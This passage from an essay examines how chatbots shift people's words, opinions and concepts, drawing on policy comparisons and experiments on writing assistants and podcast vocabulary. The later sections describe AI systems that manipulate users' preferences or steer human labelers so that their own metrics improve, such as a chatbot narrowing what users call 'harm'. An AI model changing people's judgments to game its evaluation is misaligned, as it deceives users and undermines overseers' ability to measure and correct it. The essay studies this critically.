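On 23 July 2025 President Donald Trump signed an order titled "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which allows federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Woke" once meant alert to racism, but it is now mostly a term of contempt for left-wing views on race and sex.

The first is "truth-seeking". Under the text published in the Federal Register (2025), the government's official journal, models must answer factual questions truthfully, give priority to historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty where evidence is incomplete. The second is "ideological neutrality". According to the summary of the Executive Office of the President's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025), developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological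 judgments into a model's answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and leaves guidance for the agencies to the White House budget office.

The order binds the heads of federal agencies and affects only companies that want to sell to those agencies. It also cautions that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market. Trump's own aims were broader. Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025) quotes him condemning "woke Marxist lunacy" in AI models and encouraging all American companies to reject it. A company that sells the same model to everyone might change it for all its users to keep a federal contract.

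Supporters can point out that every buyer sets requirements, and that a government should not pay for inaccurate answers. They can also cite Google, which had to stop its Gemini model from generating pictures of people after users publicized historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive images. A rule that favors accuracy over such results would be hard to object to.

The neutrality principle is harder to defend, because the order's example of an ideological dogma is DEI, short for diversity, equity and inclusion. A commentary from Brookings, a Washington research institute, raises the fair question of what a ban on such dogmas means in practice, since it surely can't require algorithms to favor discrimination. Suppose an agency asks a model whether a hiring program treats women unfairly. The accurate answer might be "yes" or "no", depending on the program, but an official who already regards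 concern about unfairness as ideology may accept only "no" as neutral.

"Neutral" would then keep its prestige, but there would be no independent test of whether a model was neutral, much as linguists had to wait for Stalin's ruling to learn what counted as "Marxist." The order's wording doesn't make this inevitable, because it forbids partisan judgments in general. An agency that applied it consistently would also reject a model that its makers had slanted to the right.

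### How easily can users switch?

The table applies the seven marks to China's rules, to the state media in training text and to the American order.

| Mark | China's rules | State media in training text | US order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monopoly of channels | Strong in mainland China, where all public services must follow the rules | Weak in English, stronger in languages with little other text | No: it covers only federal purchases |
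| 2. Suppression of alternatives | Yes | Yes, at the source: censors remove rival texts before developers can collect them | Slight: companies may drop some content to win contracts |
| 3. Punishment for deviation | Yes, mainly for companies | Not for developers or users | A company may lose a contract |
| 4. Concealment | Partly: the rules are public, but keyword lists and omissions are hard to see | Yes: the answer does not show where its wording came from | The order is public, but a company's changes to its model may not be |
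| 5. Lack of accountability | Yes | Yes | No: voters can replace the president |
| 6. Self-serving change | Yes: official wording protects the government from criticism | Yes, for the state that wrote the text | Partly: the order treats its opponents' program as a dogma |
| 7. Emptying of terms | Little: "safety" is stretched, but its contents are listed | Little: "democratic" is stretched | A risk for "neutral" |

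Chinese users can complain to the authorities that a chatbot breaks the rules, but they can't vote out the people who made the rules. Under the 2024 requirements, providers also had to take measures, such as suspending service, against anyone who entered forbidden content three times in a row or five times in a day.

The clearest difference between the Chinese rules and the American order is whether people can switch to another model. An American who dislikes the model a federal agency has bought can use a different chatbot at home. In mainland China, every legal alternative follows the same rules, and the authorities can block foreign services that don't, as they began doing with ChatGPT in February 2023. People can get around such blocks, but the experiment with Beijing students suggests that few would do so to read foreign news.

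Users outside China can switch to many other models if one refuses to answer, but a fluent description of a "training center" gives them no reason to switch. They may not even know that they are using a Chinese model, because companies elsewhere build products on models such as Qwen, which anyone can download. Yang and colleagues cite research that traced DeepSeek-R1's censorship to the model itself and not only to the company's own service, so a foreign company that copies such a model may also copy its censorship.

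Switching models helps less against state media in training text, because developers in different countries collect much of the same web. Switching languages may help more, since someone who reads both Chinese and English can ask the same question in both and compare the answers, as Waight and colleagues did. A person who reads only Uyghur can't make that comparison, however many models are available.

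## AI systems that shift usage without an order

Chatbots also affect how people write even where no government regulates the models' vocabulary. Researchers first showed this with writing assistants they had deliberately biased, and later found effects from ordinary chatbots. Some of the words chatbots use especially often have also turned up in unscripted speech. But most of these studies measured people's words or opinions, and only a few came close to measuring what people meant by their words.

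### Assistants with a built-in opinion

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. Two thirds of them wrote with an assistant running on GPT-3, an early large language model, which suggested the next words whenever they paused. The researchers had set the assistant to suggest text that favored one side, and didn't tell the writers.

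Independent judges then rated each sentence. People with the favorable assistant were about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue that social media is good, and the critical assistant had an equally large effect in the other direction. Laziness explains only part of the effect. Participants with an assistant wrote 63 percent of their sentences entirely themselves, and the effect was smaller but still clear among those who spent four to six minutes on the post.

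Participants' opinions shifted less than their writing did. In a survey after the task, 45 percent of those who had used the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35 percent of those who had written without an assistant. Few people noticed the bias. Even when the assistant contradicted their view, more than half found its suggestions balanced and reasonable.

Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, reports on a larger follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers. In its first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardized tests in schools. AI suggestions in favor of the tests moved writers' opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. People who read the same arguments as a list before writing shifted less, so new information can't fully explain the effect.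 The shift also occurred among the roughly 30 percent of users who accepted none of the suggested words.

In a second experiment, with 1,097 people, the team measured opinions on subjects such as the death penalty and fracking weeks in advance, to compare each person's views before and after. The researchers told some participants beforehand that the assistant was biased and others straight afterwards, but neither group's views shifted any less. In the two experiments together, about three quarters of those who had an assistant called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*.

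*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible explanation. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they chose from ideas that an opinionated assistant suggested. Someone who meant to write about cyberbullying might stop to consider the assistant's suggestion that social media builds communities, agree with it, and never return to cyberbullying. However, the study wasn't designed to prove cause and effect.

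All these experimenters tested a strong bias. Williams-Ceci's team measured only short-term effects, so nobody knows whether the new opinions last for weeks. As with the survey of students in Beijing, it's also impossible to tell from the answers whether people changed their minds about social media or about what "good for society" means.

### Ordinary chatbots

Most people use assistants that nobody has told to take sides. Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) tested three such models, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. In their main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs on three political proposals. One of the models then wrote another paragraph from the person's rating, notes or text, and the person could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited only 23 percent of these paragraphs,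 and in 63 percent of cases they preferred the AI version to their own.

About 10,000 readers, who didn't know AI was involved, judged both versions. The AI versions made writers seem 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale and 7.8 points more confident, as well as better educated and less angry. Readers' impressions of the writers also varied less across the AI paragraphs than across the human ones. All three models had much the same effects.

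Most writers had said they didn't want AI to make them look more extreme, so in a follow-up with 669 people, the researchers showed some participants a notice that AI tends to do this. The notice didn't change how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that AI made essays less opinionated. They had 100 Americans write about whether money leads to happiness and let 55 of them use a chatbot. The people who had the chatbot write much of their essay stayed neutral 68.9 percent more often than people without one. But participants chose how much to use it, and those with no firm opinion may have been the most willing to let it write. The results also conflict less with Röttger's than they seem to, because Röttger's participants always gave the model a position to defend.

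A second part of Abdulhai's study avoids the problem of who chose to use AI. It had three models revise each of 86 student essays on self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Even when asked only to correct grammar, the models sometimes changed the argument. One student had written that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that America was perhaps not ready. The corrected version said that the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits. This reversed the student's reason, but the model kept the conclusion that America was not ready, even though it no longer followed.

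The same team studied expert judgment in reviews of papers submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference. Detection software classed 21 percent of the reviews as AI-generated. On about 9,000 papers that had received both kinds of review, the AI reviews gave scores a point higher on average, with less weight on clarity and significance and more on matters such as reproducibility. If young researchers learn from such reviews what a good paper is, their concept of a good paper may change. This hasn't been shown, because the study measured only what the reviews contained.

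### "Delve" in podcasts

A written text can contain words that its author never chose, so unscripted speech is a better test of whether people have adopted those words. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues have since enlarged their 2024 study, *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, to 824,634 English-language podcast episodes up to April 2026. They first identified words that ChatGPT adds when it edits human writing, such as "delve", "meticulous" and "boast". To estimate how common each word would have been without ChatGPT, they combined the frequencies of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

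Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" was about 44 percent more common in science and technology podcasts than this estimate. It was about 30 percent more common in education and business podcasts, but hardly more common in a general sample and slightly less common in sports. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favored most, 28 became more frequent in the science and technology podcasts.

Other studies suggest a similar shift, but less conclusively. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found early signs of it in 1,000 talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers often prepare the wording of such talks. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) found that AI-associated words had become more common in news writing, but journalists may have pasted some of them from AI output.

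*Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a moderate rise in unscripted speech in the use of words that chatbots overuse. It also raised the serious possibility that these words were already becoming popular, and so chatbots only speed up a change that people had begun. Yakura and colleagues tested this by repeating their analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of ChatGPT's release. They found no comparable acceleration at any of them, so the words were probably not just continuing an older trend.

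They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, the players described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the other word 23 percent of the time, and only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about its word choice. This supports Klemperer's view that people pick up repeated words without noticing, at least over a few minutes. It doesn't support his further claim that people pick up attitudes along with the words, because a word like "mug" doesn't express an attitude.

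People can also drop such a word. The use of "delve" peaked around mid-2024 and then fell. In science and technology podcasts, it ended up 15 percent below the estimate. By then the press had made the word famous as a sign of AI writing, and newer versions of ChatGPT used it less. "Meticulous", "boast" and "showcase", which attracted less attention, have stayed more common.

Both parts of the study measured words, and the meaning of "delve" has probably not changed. But some listeners now infer that a person who says it gets their prose from a chatbot. The Ukrainian letter ґ became suspect in a similar way in 1933, though in that case a government arranged it.

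### From words to categories

A few experiments come closer to measuring concepts because they measured judgments about particular people or things. In *Writing with AI Can Reduce Gender Bias in Hiring Evaluations* (Liu, Lee and Bai, 2026), 672 people assessed two applicants for a financial analyst job, Jennifer and John. When an AI assistant made neutral suggestions, participants offered Jennifer about $980 a year less than John. When it suggested words such as "analytical" and "ambitious" for Jennifer, the difference shrank to about $360 and was no longer statistically significant. The suggestions didn't significantly change whom people would hire, and fewer participants expected to enjoy working with Jennifer.

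The aim here was to reduce a bias, and many people would welcome the result. The participants probably meant the same thing by "analytical" as before, but they had become more willing to apply the word to Jennifer. They then paid her more as they would pay someone who fit that description.

In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether sets of twelve faces were more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer about a third of the time when the AI disagreed with them, and almost never when it agreed.

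Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara come closest to measuring a concept in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025). They hired 410 people online to sort quotations from community discussions under headings such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people read each quotation, and a heading counted as correct if at least three of them chose it. Some groups saw headings that GPT-4 or another model had suggested, while others worked without suggestions.

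On the main set of 200 quotations, people who worked without seeing GPT-4's suggestions agreed with only 40 percent of them. People who saw the suggestions agreed with 81 to 87 percent, and labeling the suggestions as AI-generated made little difference. The suggestions also changed what a reader would conclude about the community. People applied the heading "basing decisions on data", which describes a reason for getting vaccinated, to 4 quotations without the suggestions and to 19 with them.

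Schroeder and colleagues then used the human answers to grade GPT-4, as researchers often do. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.47 against the people who had worked alone and 0.79 against those who had seen its suggestions. GPT-4's answers were identical both times, and its score rose because the people who had seen its suggestions gave answers closer to its own.

The annotators may have adopted GPT-4's idea of "basing decisions on data", or they may have kept their own idea and accepted plausible suggestions in doubtful cases. Asking them to sort new quotations afterwards without suggestions would help show which happened. They were also paid strangers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and an expert with firm views might resist the suggestions.

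### Two ways to halve "harm"

Suppose a company wants its chatbot to produce less harm, and measures harm by counting the outputs that users label "harmful". At first, users label 100 of every 1,000 outputs harmful, and the company wants to reduce that to 50. The count is the number of outputs that are harmful by the old usage, multiplied by the share of those that users still call harmful.

| Situation | Harmful by the old usage | Share that users still label | Score |
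|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 100% | 100 |
| The outputs improve | 50 | 100% | 50 |
| The usage shifts | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| A little of both | 80 | 62.5% | 50 |

The company sees only the last column, which is the same for all three ways of reaching its target. In the third row, people receive as many insults or dangerous instructions as before, but half of them no longer count.

A chatbot can change how people use the word "harmful" without anyone planning it. Suppose a company tests two versions of its chatbot and keeps the one whose remarks users report as harmful less often. The second version is no safer, but when users object to an insult, it tends to describe the insult as "blunt feedback". Some users begin to see such remarks that way and stop reporting them, so the company keeps the second version. After many such rounds, the chatbot may have become very good at changing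 what people call harm, although everyone involved wanted to reduce harm.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike studied the general form of this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020). A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can improve its score by making better predictions or by making its audience easier to predict, for example by driving away readers with unusual tastes. They point out that changing users isn't always bad, since a collision warning system should change how people drive. They also warn that an AI trained on human feedback could do better by changing people's preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

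An incentive of this kind can exist without a system ever finding it. In the simplest test, a program repeatedly had to predict random numbers, and one kind of wrong prediction made later numbers easier to predict. A standard learning program didn't exploit this. But programs often did when researchers trained several copies together and repeatedly replaced the worst fifth with versions of the best. This selection could favor copies that had made their later numbers easier to predict. A company that keeps whichever chatbot draws fewer complaints selects in a similar way.

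In a simulated news service, the same process changed readers' interests faster and further. The researchers built the simulation so that articles changed readers, which means it can't show how easily real people change. They also tried moving each program between separate copies of its environment, to stop it from benefiting from changes it had made. This worked in the simple tests but not in the news service.

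In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll and colleagues proposed predicting how a recommender would change its users' preferences before deployment, and penalizing it in training for changes outside a range defined as safe. In simulations, the penalized systems stayed significantly closer to that range. Someone must decide in advance which changes are safe, and researchers cannot observe preferences directly to check the predictions.

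The company could easily check whether the use of "harm" has shifted by keeping the original 100 outputs and asking today's users to label them again. If they label only 50 as harmful, usage has shifted. Comparing their labels with those of people who have never used the chatbot would help show whether the chatbot caused this. The change might still be an improvement. For example, users may at first have reported accurate but frightening medical advice as harmful, and later learned that they needed it. Someone would therefore have to read the outputs to judge whether there was a good reason for the shift.

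Röttger and colleagues found a milder incentive of this sort in real people. Telling a model to preserve the writer's position did not make it exaggerate less. Generating several drafts and choosing the one predicted to be most faithful cut the exaggeration by more than half, but writers then preferred the AI text to their own in only 48.8 percent of cases, down from 58.9 percent. A developer who trains a model to please its users therefore has a reason to leave the exaggeration in.

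Some steps toward the "harm" case have already been observed. People adopt chatbots' words and accept their labels, which can raise a model's score even when the model hasn't changed. The evidence that a learning system can come to exploit its influence on users comes from simulations by Krueger's and Carroll's teams. None of these studies found a chatbot in public use narrowing the word that defines its own goal. That remains a prediction, though every part of the mechanism is fairly ordinary.

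### The marks when nobody gives an order

No single company controls all the channels through which people learn words, since several make chatbots and people still learn from friends, books and television. But switching between chatbots would give a writer little protection, because Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT distorted people's opinions in much the same way.

Chatbots don't remove rival words either, and nobody punishes people for using those words. If anything, the new usage now puts speakers at a slight disadvantage, because saying "delve" can make them sound like a machine. An assistant may keep an idea out of a writer's mind by suggesting another first, but this resembles suppression only weakly, because the writer can still think of the idea later or find it in a library.

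Most people in the experiments were unaware of the influence, but as with the Nazis' use of "fanatical", people's unawareness alone doesn't amount to concealment. A company would be concealing a shift in usage if it learned that the shift had lowered its count of "harm" and advertised the drop as progress in safety.

Participants who were warned that an assistant was biased changed their opinions just as much as those who weren't. This is a problem for one of the three checks that Queloz and Bieber want on anyone who changes a concept, the requirement to announce the change openly. Openness is still worth having because it lets critics and regulators object, but it doesn't seem to protect users.

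Accountability is weak because nobody decided to change how a word is used. Users can abandon the chatbot, but they have no decision to appeal. This matters little for a word like "mug" but a great deal for "harm", because the public holds the company to account partly by complaining about harm. The case then resembles Queloz and Bieber's imaginary country, where voters come to judge a ministry by standards the ministry has taught them.

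The spread of "delve" served nobody in particular, but a narrower meaning of "harm" would be self-serving in effect, because it would shield the company from complaints that the old meaning supported. The sixth mark is based on the assumption that somebody chose the change, and here the company might benefit without anyone having chosen it. I think the mark should still count, because users lose the same protection whether or not anyone intended it.

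The word "harm" could narrow and still have a clear meaning, for example if users settled on a stricter test such as physical injury. It is more likely to lose its meaning when a system helps produce the labels used to judge that system, as GPT-4 did when its score rose to 0.79. If annotators always followed the model's suggestions, an output would count as harmful whenever the model classed it as harmful, and people could no longer use the labels to show that the model was wrong.
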